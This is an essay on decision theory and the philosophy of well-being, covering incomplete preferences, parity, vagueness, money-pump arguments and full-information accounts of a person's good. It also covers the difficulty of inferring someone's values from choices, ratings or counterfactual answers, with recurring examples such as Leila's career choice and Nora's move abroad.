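Information is most useful when the person has a preference she hasn't yet discovered. Someone choosing between two flats may not realise that she prefers the smaller one until she works out how long she would spend on the bus from the other. If she has no preference yet and could form either one, she might come to prefer whichever flat she happened to visit on a sunny day, and another version of her with the same facts about rent and buses could come to prefer the other.

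Other gaps remain however long she thinks. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who can't say whether she would prefer that two particular acquaintances die or that a particular friend does. Learning more about the three people would probably make it harder to say. Information can even create a gap. Someone who prefers Vienna to Lisbon for its museums may no longer be able to rank the two cities after learning about the beaches near Lisbon.

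Completeness may also seem to ask too much of a finite mind. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that our actions have infinitely many possible outcomes and that we can't form preferences about all of them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, replies that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. A calculator can similarly work out sums it hasn't stored. On this definition, Nora can have a preference between two jobs she has never thought about. Her preferences have a gap only if she would fail to rank the jobs even after comparing them.

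### A pay rise that doesn't settle the matter

The best-known argument that such gaps exist uses an example from *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002). Suppose Leila is choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer (L) and one as a philosopher (P). After careful thought, she prefers neither. Then the law firm raises its offer by $1,000 a year (L+). She prefers L+ to L, since it is the same job with more money, but she still doesn't prefer L+ to P.

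The rise makes L+ better than L. If Leila had been indifferent between L and P, L would be exactly as good as P, and by transitivity L+ would be better than P. But she doesn't prefer L+ to P, so she wasn't indifferent. She also had no preference between L and P, so she must have had a gap. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and Ronald de Sousa published the first version in 1974.

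Options can resist comparison even in minor choices. Bales and colleagues imagine someone who can't decide between bowling and a picnic, and then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. She would rather pay the old fare, but the increase doesn't make her prefer bowling. Unlike Luce's coffee drinker, who couldn't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, she knows about the ten cents and cares about it, but not enough to decide between two such different activities.

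A small improvement can therefore test whether someone has a preferential gap or is indifferent. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, contrasts indifference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills with a gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to either pot creates a preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may not. Gustafsson notes that without some insensitivity of this kind, an agent with gaps would act just like an indifferent one, so the distinction would have no practical importance.

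### Running the argument backwards

The small-improvement argument assumes transitivity. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, shows that we can assume completeness instead and reach the opposite conclusion. If Leila's preferences are complete and she prefers neither L nor P, she must be indifferent between them. And if she doesn't prefer L+ to P, then P must be at least as good as L+ in her view. So we get

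L ≽ P ≽ L+ ≻ L.

This is a cycle with a strict step, the pattern Suzumura's theorem rules out. Leila's judgements break transitivity if we read her lack of preference as indifference, and completeness if we read it as a gap. Her judgements alone give us no reason to prefer either reading.

Some versions of the argument avoid mentioning transitivity by assuming that we can substitute equally good options for each other in any comparison. Raleigh replies that this assumption already includes the part of transitivity that the argument needs. So anyone who uses Leila's case against completeness has to show separately that transitivity is more secure than completeness. Raleigh thinks this is far from obvious, given the disputes over money pumps and over Temkin's view of value. He also cites an experiment by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter suggesting that most people would violate transitivity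 in such cases.

This is a good objection to the argument's usual conclusion, but it doesn't help someone who wants idealised preferences to meet all three conditions. Whichever reading we choose, no complete and transitive ranking agrees with everything Leila has told us. A modeller who wants such a ranking has to reject one of her judgements, and corrected coverage allows this only if some rule marks that judgement as an error. Whether a rule should do so depends on what explains her judgements.

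### Ignorance, incomparability or parity

The simplest explanation is that Leila doesn't know enough. Raleigh describes Donald Regan's view that a fully rational person would never make all of Leila's judgements, and would say only that she was uncertain how the careers compared. On Regan's view, either one career is better or they are exactly equal. If he is right, a fully informed Leila would have a complete ranking, and the modeller could treat her original judgements as errors.

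In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang doubts that there is always a precise truth about whether one more dollar would make one of two very different careers better than the other. Subjectivists have a further reason for doubt. They can say that Leila doesn't know what her informed self would prefer, but her informed self knows all the facts, including those about her own psychology. If the informed Leila still makes the same judgements, missing information can't be the reason.

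Perhaps the careers are incomparable, so that no ranking of them is correct. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, defines two options as incomparable if it would be irrational to prefer either one and also irrational to be indifferent. A person forced to choose would pick one, but she would still see reasons on both sides that she couldn't weigh against each other. On this view, an informed Leila would understand both careers perfectly and still have a gap in her preferences, and a trustee who recorded a preference on her behalf would be making it up.

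Chang herself thinks the careers are "on a par". She sees this as a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equally good, that can hold between very different things of roughly similar value. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems the greater artist, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because a slightly better Mozart wouldn't clearly surpass Michelangelo.

To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are nevertheless comparable, Chang starts with a bad sculptor who is clearly worse than Mozart. She then imagines the sculptor improving in small steps, each in one respect, until he is as good as Michelangelo. No single small improvement seems able to turn someone who is comparable with Mozart into someone who isn't, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

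This resembles the old argument that a single grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain can never turn a heap into something else. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable with" in the same illegitimate way. Rabinowicz is also unconvinced by Chang's argument, but thinks parity is possible. He defines two options as on a par if a rational person may prefer either one. Two fully informed versions of Leila could then disagree about the careers without either having made a mistake.

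Chang thinks that when two careers are on a par, Leila can commit herself to philosophy and so give herself a new reason to choose it. That reason would settle the choice, but it is difficult to see how an idealised adviser could make the commitment for her. If Leila-Plus committed herself to philosophy, the commitment would belong to Leila-Plus. The adviser could accurately report that the careers were on a par and leave Leila to decide whether to commit to one.

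### Vagueness

John Broome offers a different explanation in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. Suppose we keep the philosophy career fixed and vary the lawyer's salary. If the salary is very low, philosophy is better, and if it is high enough, law is better. At salaries in between, neither career is definitely better, just as some colours between orange and red are neither definitely red nor definitely not red.

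We could make "better career" precise by choosing an exact salary at which law overtakes philosophy. Many choices would be acceptable. L+ is better than L on all of them, but better than P on only some. So Leila can say that the rise improves the law job without saying that it makes law the better career. On Broome's account, it is definitely true that one career is better or that they are equal, but it isn't definite which of these is true.

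If the careers were incomparable or on a par in a way that wasn't vague, there would be salaries at which law was definitely not better, definitely not worse and definitely not equal. Broome calls this "hard" incommensurateness and doubts that it exists, partly because the case for law should become steadily stronger as the salary rises through the disputed range. Vagueness can explain this, because law is better on more and more of the acceptable choices. In a hard range the answer would be the same at every salary, and there would be no obvious sense in which the case for law was getting stronger.

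Broome once made a more ambitious argument. Suppose it is definitely false that philosophy is better than law, but not definitely false that law is better than philosophy. Law then has an advantage, so Broome reasoned that it must definitely be better. This "collapsing principle" would rule out most hard ranges, because their edges would be vague in this way.

Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle. He prefers large countries to others for his holidays and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, while France may or may not count as better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely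 not large. Broome accepts the counterexample but thinks it too contrived to matter much. Elson is sympathetic to Broome's conclusion, and *Incommensurability as vagueness* (2017) defends it without the principle.

Chang objects that we can settle a vague question by stipulation, but not a hard choice. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and there is nothing left to find out. But if Leila decides to call law the better career, she still faces the same choice. This seems to describe accurately how hard choices feel, and Chang insists that it is more than a feeling. A defender of vagueness can reply that Leila's question stays open because she wants a reason to choose one career, and redefining "better" doesn't give her a reason.

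For a trustee, vagueness means that full information would produce many rankings rather than one. Each would be complete and transitive, and the trustee could rely on whatever held in all of them.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that comparability is part of the logic of all comparative expressions, including "better". If someone tells us that John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we can infer that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glofer" means. They think a similar rule guarantees that, for any two things we can assess as careers, at least one is as good a career as the other.

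Some of their arguments use the principle that if one thing is good and another isn't, the first is better. Suppose a career in law is incomparable with one in philosophy whether law pays $80,000, $120,000 or anything in between. By the principle, at each of those salaries, either both careers are good or neither is. So no standard for a good career could count law as good at $120,000 but not at $80,000, which is odd. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson, 2024) replies to these arguments.

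Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, their thesis doesn't help a trustee much. It is compatible with ignorance and vagueness, so Leila's informed self might know that one career was at least as good as the other but have no way to say which.

### Trades that exploit a gap

Some philosophers think gaps, like cycles, are irrational because they can cost a person money. Suppose Leila has a contract for the law job. A recruiter offers to exchange it for the philosophy job, and she accepts, since she has no preference between them. He then offers to exchange the philosophy job for L−, the law job at $1,000 less than her original salary. If the $1,000 cut is too small to make her prefer philosophy, she may accept again, and she will have lost $1,000 a year.

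But Leila's preferences never required her to accept either offer, whereas Francene wanted each trade that cost her money. Leila can avoid the loss if she remembers what she has given up. Thornley proposes that an agent who has turned down an option should never later choose anything she considers worse than it. Leila turned down L when she took P, so under this rule she refuses L−.

This rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. If she gave up X and must now choose between Y and Z, and Y is worse than X, the rule tells her to choose Z. This goes against her preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then both would be worse than X, and she would have foreseen this and kept X. If she didn't know what offers were coming, Thornley would blame any loss on her lack of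 knowledge, not on her preferences.

Gustafsson thinks the rule is a mistake. In his view, a rational person considers only the options she can still reach. By the time the recruiter offers L−, the original contract is gone, and its loss is a sunk cost that shouldn't affect her. He also describes a series of offers that is harder to escape. Leila again starts with L, and the offers end as soon as she accepts one:

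1. She can exchange L for the same job with $1,000 less.
2. She can exchange L for the same job with $2,000 less.
3. She can exchange L for philosophy.
4. She can exchange L for philosophy with $1,000 less.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps L. Suppose none of the pay cuts is large enough to give her a preference between law and philosophy. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, so refusing the third risks leaving her with the worse-paid philosophy job and can't lead to anything she prefers to the philosophy job at full pay. If she is cautious, she will therefore accept the third offer. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between law with a $2,000 cut and philosophy, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a $2,000 cut and can't lead to anything she prefers to law with a $1,000 cut. So she accepts the first offer and loses $1,000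 a year to keep the job she already had.

Under Thornley's rule, she keeps the $1,000. She won't accept law with $2,000 less after refusing it with $1,000 less, or philosophy at lower pay after refusing it at higher pay. So if she refuses the first offer, she can end up only in philosophy or her original job, and she has no reason to pay to avoid either.

So the argument depends on whether past options may guide a choice between two things when a person's preferences don't. Gustafsson's principle is plausible when the person has a preference, which is why resolute choice is awkward for Francene, who would have to refuse a ticket she wants. It is much less compelling for someone like Leila, who has no preference. She has to choose some other way, and she can take account of what she turned down without giving up anything she prefers.

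Chang doubts that we should always try to avoid ending up with a worse version of an option we could have had. Someone might turn down a banking job with a bonus to work in interior design, then change her mind and move to banking when the bank no longer offers the bonus. Chang thinks a rational person may accept losing the bonus to change the direction of her life. Committing herself to design could rule out the switch, because the banking job without the bonus might then no longer be on a par with design.

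### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" show that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They usually conclude that a sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility. An agent with incomplete preferences can't do that, so the theorems would imply that advanced agents have complete preferences. Thornley examined the cited theorems and argued that none of them implies this.

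The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem both assume completeness, and neither mentions dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that some agents would accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they concern degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that agents need complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies, since it shows that only strategies that maximise expected utility avoid being dominated. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

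The remaining arguments are money pumps, which are not theorems because they need extra assumptions, such as Gustafsson's assumption about ignoring past options. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they are in doubt if the one for completeness fails. But Gustafsson's argument against cycles of strict preference doesn't depend on completeness. So someone can accept Thornley's defence of Leila and still think that Francene and Nora have a problem.

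In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that agents with incomplete preferences would do better with complete ones. Wentworth had previously argued that such agents would gain nothing from the change. Their example is two people sharing a pizza. One likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. The other likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They exchange their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

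Suppose they have mushroom, and someone offers them anchovy and then pepperoni. The first person vetoes the anchovy, so they never get the chance to exchange it for pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom. They could instead agree in advance to use a lottery to decide when each gives up a veto. The first person would then allow some exchanges of mushroom for anchovy, and the other would allow some exchanges of anchovy for pepperoni. If they set the odds so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, they have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, and both are better off. Each result of the lottery fills gaps in their joint preferences.

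Leila could be in the same position, with a concern for pay and a concern for ideas that each have a veto. L corresponds to mushroom, P to anchovy and L+ to pepperoni. If she refuses to leave L for P, she may miss a chance to move on to L+.

But she doesn't need to fill the gap if she can see both offers coming, because she can accept P as a step towards L+. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for their agents to plan ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. They suggest that this could be realistic if a designer, or a process such as evolution, chose the agent's preferences in advance. They also assume that both people expect the same offers, and they don't present the argument as fully rigorous.

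The gain is more plausible when an agent can't predict its opportunities. But the gain gives Leila a reason to act as if her preferences were complete, and doesn't show that they already were. The lottery could have filled the gaps in her preferences differently, and a trustee who used it would get a ranking that depended on the odds of various job offers as well as on what Leila values.

### Several utility functions instead of one

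If some gaps survive full information, a trustee needs a way to represent them, and a single utility function can't do that. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann, who considered completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, showed that we can drop it and still find a function that gives each option a higher number than any option it is preferred to. But the function might also give L a higher number than P when Leila has no preference between them, and nobody could tell from the numbers alone.

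Using a set of functions avoids this problem. One option counts as at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high a number. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that preferences over gambles can be represented this way, using expected utilities, if they are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity. Of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the three authors dropped only completeness.

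Suppose two functions represent Leila's preferences, one giving more weight to pay and the other to ideas. The table adds a job teaching law.

| Option | More weight on pay | More weight on ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Law (L) | 10 | 6 |
| Law with $1,000 more (L+) | 11 | 7 |
| Philosophy (P) | 8 | 9 |
| Teaching law | 8.5 | 7 |

Both functions rank L+ above L, but they differ on whether L or P is better, and on whether L+ or P is better. Together they give the judgements that no single utility function could represent. If she can have any of the four jobs, a trustee can rule out L and teaching. L+ is better than L on both functions, and it is better than teaching on one and equal on the other.

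The set also contains information about gambles. If L+ is unavailable, Leila has no preference between teaching and law, or between teaching and philosophy. But a coin toss between law and philosophy averages 9 on one function and 7.5 on the other, which is more than teaching scores on either. So a trustee who compared the jobs only in pairs would keep teaching on the list, even though Leila would do better to toss a coin.

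How to interpret the functions depends on why Leila has the gap. On Broome's account, each function is an acceptable way to make "better" precise. On Rabinowicz's account of parity, each is a ranking that a rational person may have. If the careers are incomparable, the functions may be just a convenient way to record her preferences. In every case, adding a function to the set can create new gaps but cannot close any. A trustee who included every function that fitted Leila's record would be left with little more than the comparisons she had already made.

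The trustee also has less guidance, because the functions don't determine whether Leila should take L+ or P. A trustee who chooses between them arbitrarily on several occasions needs something like Thornley's rule to avoid leaving her worse off. Under uncertainty, it isn't even clear when an option is acceptable. Bales and colleagues point out that standard decision theory provides no guidance for people with incomplete preferences.

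Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes gets the law contract and which gets the philosophy contract, then adds $1,000 a year to whichever contract is in the left-hand envelope. Leila doesn't know how the coin landed. If the extra money adds one point to the philosophy contract on each function, as it does to the law contract, the left-hand envelope averages 10 on one function and 8.5 on the other, while the right-hand one averages 9 and 7.5. Prospectism, a theory Caspar Hare proposed for people with incomplete preferences, therefore allows only the left-hand envelope, because an option is allowed only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one way of filling the gaps in the person's preferences.

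Bales and colleagues reject prospectism. They argue that a choice is rationally permissible if, however things turn out, its result is no worse than the result of any alternative. The right-hand envelope passes this test. If it contains philosophy, the left-hand one contains law with $1,000 more, and if it contains law, the left-hand one contains philosophy with $1,000 more. Leila has no preference in either case. A trustee who picks the right-hand envelope gives up $1,000 a year that both of Leila's utility functions count in favour of the left, but once both envelopes are open, Leila won't prefer the left-hand one.

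## What value data there are, and whether one idealised person can take them in

Leila's trustee knew how she compared her jobs. Most of what people reveal about their values doesn't come as clear comparisons, so a trustee has to interpret it before ranking anything. For the idealised self, the problem is that judging whole lives may take more knowledge than one person can hold.

### What each kind of data can reveal

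Suppose Nora's trustee looks beyond her three comparisons. Nora has twice applied for jobs abroad and twice withdrawn. She tells her friends she would love to leave, but she felt relieved after each withdrawal. She regrets how little she saw of her grandfather before he died. After long thought, she believes she owes her mother some of her time but not her career. She still wishes pay mattered less to her.

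| Kind of data | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | What she will give up to get something | She may act from habit, haste or a false belief |
| Statements | Her reasons, and her attitude to options she has never had | She may want to please the listener |
| Considered judgements | What she thinks after weighing both sides | She may leave out whatever she can't put into words |
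| Feelings | Concerns she hasn't noticed or won't admit | Tiredness or fear may be the cause |
| Regrets | How an option turned out compared with her hopes | She never lived the alternative |
| Meta-preferences | Which of her motives she endorses | She may only be repeating what other people admire |

Nora's withdrawals and her relief count against the job abroad, while her statements and her considered judgement count for it. A trustee who relies most on choices will treat her talk of leaving as a daydream, and one who relies most on judgements will put the withdrawals down to nerves. The data don't determine how many statements outweigh a choice.

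Such conflicts arise even when two kinds of data concern the same pair of options. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may choose A over B yet give B the higher number when they rate the two separately. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use this and other findings to question how companies train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers. They argue that a rating may express a genuine preference, a preference formed on the spot, a misunderstanding of the question, or no attitude at all. For example, two people may rate the same answer differently for "helpfulness" only because one takes the word to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

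They count a preference as genuine if it stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits her related attitudes. In two collections of ratings, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

A trustee could adopt this test as a rule for corrected coverage, since she can choose it before seeing any ranking. But it would sometimes discard the answers of someone who cares deeply about two conflicting things, because those answers may change from week to week, and it could keep a prejudice that has stayed the same for decades. Ghafouri and colleagues partly allow for this. They think it may be reasonable to record a weak preference for A if a person chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, provided the variation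 comes from real considerations and not from the order of the options on the screen.

### Why behaviour does not fix values

One way to avoid weighing feelings against choices is to use only choices. Bernheim, an economist at Stanford, proposes a standard of welfare that respects people's choices directly, without unverifiable assumptions about what they were trying to achieve. But idealised preferences require a guess about people's aims, because a trustee who wants to correct Nora's mistakes has to know what she was trying to achieve when she made them.

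Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer a person's preferences from her behaviour alone. They describe a person with two components. Her *reward function* R scores each action in each situation according to what she wants. Her *planner* p turns those wants into actions, and includes all her skills and biases. Together they produce her behaviour, π, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

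Suppose Ruth makes three choices about money:

| Ruth's options | What she does | Points if she wants savings | Points if she wants to be rid of her money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a bonus or spend it | Saves it | Save 1, spend 0 | Save −1, spend 0 |
| Skip a sale or go to it | Skips it | Skip 1, go 0 | Skip −1, go 0 |
| Take the bus or a taxi | Takes the bus | Bus 1, taxi 0 | Bus −1, taxi 0 |

Three accounts of Ruth fit the table exactly. In the first, she wants savings and always picks the action with the most points. In the second, she wants to be rid of her money but is so bad at getting what she wants that she always picks the action with the fewest points. Her behaviour is the same because both the sign of every reward and the planner are reversed. In the third, she wants nothing, and her planner produces these three actions whatever her goals are.

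The same trick works for any behaviour and any goal. Watching Ruth for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. An AI that guesses her goal wrongly could serve her badly. However it acts on her behalf, its performance would be at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

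Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity is no reason to prefer the first account of Ruth to the second, though most people would reject the second because it seems needlessly complicated. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The reversed account needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. The account on which Ruth wants nothing is probably simpler than any realistic one, because a realistic account would have to describe her biases. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined exactly what makes one reasonable, but it would be odd if Ruth's values depended on the choice of language.

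In practice, the doubt usually concerns only part of what someone does. If Ruth saves carefully but buys a lottery ticket every Friday, she may be a saver who misjudges the odds, or she may enjoy a few hours of hoping. The trustee needs to know which, because corrected coverage counts her ticket purchases as data only in the second case.

If we ask Ruth what she wants, her answer is also behaviour, and someone who always chose the wrong means to her ends might choose the wrong words too. We don't believe that about Ruth, because we assume that people mostly say what they mean and are moderately good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative", because we can't derive them from observation alone. They also point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so we must already share many of these assumptions.

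### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Later work mostly accepts this result and looks for assumptions strong enough to get around it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that methods which use only behaviour have to assume some link between what people want and what they do. Some researchers estimate the link from tasks where the goal is obvious. For instance, drivers don't want to hit obstacles, so their collisions are a measure of their skill. The estimate is useful for other tasks only if people make similar mistakes when the goal isn't obvious. Nora's driving mistakes would reveal little about the mistakes she makes when she chooses between careers.

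*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that people improve. In one version of its model, a person's average loss, compared with following the best policy from the start, shrinks towards zero. The paper proves that an observer can infer the goals of some such learners with a guaranteed degree of accuracy, and that no such guarantee is possible for others. Railton's Lonnie, who found out over several trips which drinks suited him when he was ill, is roughly this kind of learner. Nora, however, may choose a career only two or three times, which leaves her little room to improve.

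*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) is more optimistic. It fits a richer model than usual to people's choices in economic games and concludes that we can recover the values behind a choice in fine detail, with a reliable measure of the remaining uncertainty. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model includes an assumption about how people turn values into choices. The measure of uncertainty doesn't cover the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

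Another approach uses the connections between a person's values. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that he has never had to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone could guess it from knowing that he values his health. He proposes that software make the same kind of inference. The value of an outcome is then what it is worth for its own sake, plus the difference it makes to other things the person values.

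His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. Her expected loss falls from 20 to 8, so being vaccinated is worth 12 to her, even if she sees nothing good in the injection itself. An ordinary utility function would record the 12 but not the reason for it, so it couldn't show that she would lose interest in the vaccine if she learned it didn't work.

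This method could fill many gaps in a record without inventing preferences. It also helps with mistakes. If we know that Ben hates anchovies, we can guess that he picked up a tin of them by accident. But the method assumes that people's values fit together as means and ends, and we doubt this when someone's preferences form a cycle. It is also less useful for ends that don't serve anything further. If Nora values both interesting work and her mother's company for their own sake, neither value explains the other, and we can't infer how much of one she would give up for the other. Even where the method works, de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help a man smoke when he wants to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless.

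### What she would say if someone asked

Nora has never made most of the comparisons her trustee would like to have. One way to fill the gaps is to use counterfactual data, meaning what she would say if a friend asked her a certain question or showed her a certain argument. This idealises her very little, because we imagine her with the mental abilities she already has.

However, small differences in how someone raises the subject can change the answer. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, describes Jackie, who says her life couldn't be going better. She doesn't know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in exactly this position, calls the woman's life pitiable, and says her own life wouldn't be worth living if it happened to her. That afternoon she finds out about the affair. Campbell suggests that she may now decide her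 life isn't pitiable, because it contains friendships and projects that she had undervalued.

The answer a trustee recorded would have depended on whether the trustee asked Jackie to imagine the affair or told her about it. It isn't obvious which answer is better. Her verdict on the film may have been impartial or merely cold, and her later verdict may show a fuller understanding of her life or a need to protect herself.

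Wording can affect people's choices even when the information stays the same. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. An idealised patient would know that the two descriptions are equivalent, so she would give the same answer to both. But she would still have to decide whether to be reassured by the survivors or worried by the deaths, and she couldn't decide that just by knowing that the numbers match. Arguments have a similar effect, since Savage's case for the sure-thing principle and Allais's case against it each persuaded some readers.

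Ghafouri and colleagues describe how political scientists explain such results. People hold a range of considerations about each subject, rather than one stored attitude, and answer from whichever ones the question brings to mind. Nora may choose her mother's town if asked whether she would regret missing her mother's last years, but choose to go abroad if asked whether her mother would want to be the reason she gave up her career. Both questions are fair, and neither tells her anything she didn't know.

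If a trustee could learn Nora's answer to every fair question, the pattern might be informative. Choosing her mother's town in 95 cases out of 100 would be good evidence of a preference, while 50 out of 100 would look more like a gap. But someone has to decide which questions are fair and how many versions of each to count, and those decisions affect the total. Nora also can't answer them all, because each answer may influence the next. She might pick her first answer almost at random and then defend it to avoid contradicting herself. So most of the counterfactual data would be predictions that depend on the same assumptions as any other inference from her behaviour.

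### Sobel's amnesiac

Suppose the trustee somehow solves all these problems and gives Nora-Plus, Nora's idealised self, complete information about Nora's possible lives. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that an idealised self like Nora-Plus couldn't make proper use of that information, and called the whole approach "unworkable".

He relied on two claims. The first is that a person can judge some lives only by living them, since no description fully conveys what they are like. The second is that living one life can make her unable to experience another as it would really be. In a later article, Sobel illustrates the second claim with first kisses. If an idealised person tried each of her possible first kisses to find out what it would be like, only one could be her first, and by the tenth she would be too experienced to feel what a beginner feels.

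The obvious solution is Sobel's amnesia model, in which Nora-Plus lives the life abroad and then loses all memory of it. She lives the life near her mother, forgets that too, and goes on until she has lived every life she might lead. Then all the memories come back at once, and she decides which life is best.

Sobel doubted that the returning memories would be enough. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains that suddenly remembering a life from one point of view may be very different from living it from another. Suppose life near her mother would make Nora unambitious and content. Nora-Plus accurately remembers the contentment but no longer has the outlook that produced it. She also remembers running a department abroad, and from that point of view the contentment may look like giving up.

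Taking in thousands of lifetimes of memories might also drive her mad. We could stipulate that Nora-Plus stays sane, but anyone who could stay sane through that might be too unlike Nora to speak for her.

Sobel also worried that Nora-Plus might conclude that the actual Nora would be better off dead. Heathwood's disgusted adviser reached a similar verdict out of contempt, but Nora-Plus could reach it out of pity. She has understood almost everything, and may see Nora's life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury. Sobel allowed that such advice could be right, since death is sometimes better for a person than the life she would otherwise have. But Nora-Plus would be judging Nora's life by the contrast with her own abilities, and a life can be well worth living even if it compares badly with hers.

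All this rests on a more general point, which Murphy quotes from Sobel's article, that our limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Nora's time with her mother matters to her partly because there won't be much of it. Someone who had already lived through every version of those years might not find them precious.

### Rosati and Loeb

Sobel's arguments concern how an idealised person could gather the experience she needs. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) questions whether any one person could have all that experience, however she gathered it. In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) illustrates Rosati's argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity. A person can fully appreciate the first life only if she is sensitive to other people's feelings, and the second only if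 those feelings don't trouble her. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change her character so completely between them that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

Comparing lives is harder than comparing flavours of ice cream because a life shapes the tastes that a person would use to judge it. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change anyone's palate, so the same person can go on to try the peach.

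Rosati also argues that even if such an adviser could exist, the actual person might have no reason to listen. For example, someone who bluntly points out her friends' faults may not care how they feel about it. Her adviser has to feel their discomfort to understand the situation, and so may want her to be kinder. If she lacks that empathy, the advice may mean as little to her as being told to order chocolate pie would mean to someone who hates chocolate.

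Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, traces the difficulty to two ideas that make these theories attractive. The first is that a person's good should depend on her own motivations, since otherwise she might have no reason to care about it, and the second is that she judges better when she knows more. Loeb argues that no single theory can accommodate both. In Nora's case, a little information would probably improve her judgement and leave her motivations recognisably hers. After she had absorbed thousands of lives, it would be much less clear that her motivations were still Nora's.

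### How much the idealised self needs to know

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. If it means everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the theory herself. Nora-Plus would then not have to take in thousands of lifetimes, but she would know some possible lives much better than others, so her ranking would partly reflect which ones she happened to understand.

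We can also question whether Nora-Plus has to live a life to judge it. Without trying either one, she can see that a career with constant back pain is worse than the same career without it. Sobel himself points out that the philosopher David Lewis asked only for completely accurate powers of imagination, not for every true fact. Judging lives by imagining them works best when they are much alike. Nora's hardest comparison is between lives that would give her different characters. To imagine both accurately, she would have to take up each outlook in turn, which brings back Rosati's problem.

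Campbell offers the most detailed defence of the amnesia model. His idealised person can relive any life as often as she likes, forgetting everything else each time, and then compares the lives two at a time. Loeb worries that repetition would leave her bored or bitter, but Campbell replies that with amnesia every visit is like the first. He concedes to Rosati that nobody could fully appreciate a sadist's pleasures and a philanthropist's at the same moment, but argues that we can still compare them, just as we know whether we prefer chocolate or strawberry without being able to fully taste both at once.

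He also turns the comparisons into a ranking by giving each life two points for every comparison it wins and one for every comparison she can't decide. Suppose she can't tell which of X and Y is better, or which of Y and Z is better, but can tell that X is better than Z. X then scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1. This ranking is complete and transitive, but it puts X above Y even though she couldn't tell which was better, much as a threshold model would do with Luce's cups of coffee.

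But Campbell gets this result by changing the question from which life the person would want to which life would be most satisfying from the inside. He thinks anyone who could experience the lives would give much the same answer, since even a laboratory rat can show which of two experiences it liked better. The most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and her idealised self could know this and still be appalled by it. Campbell accepts that the objection about an adviser with no standpoint of her own applies more naturally to judgements of value than to his ratings of satisfaction. If Nora cares about anything besides how her life feels, his ranking leaves out some of her value data.

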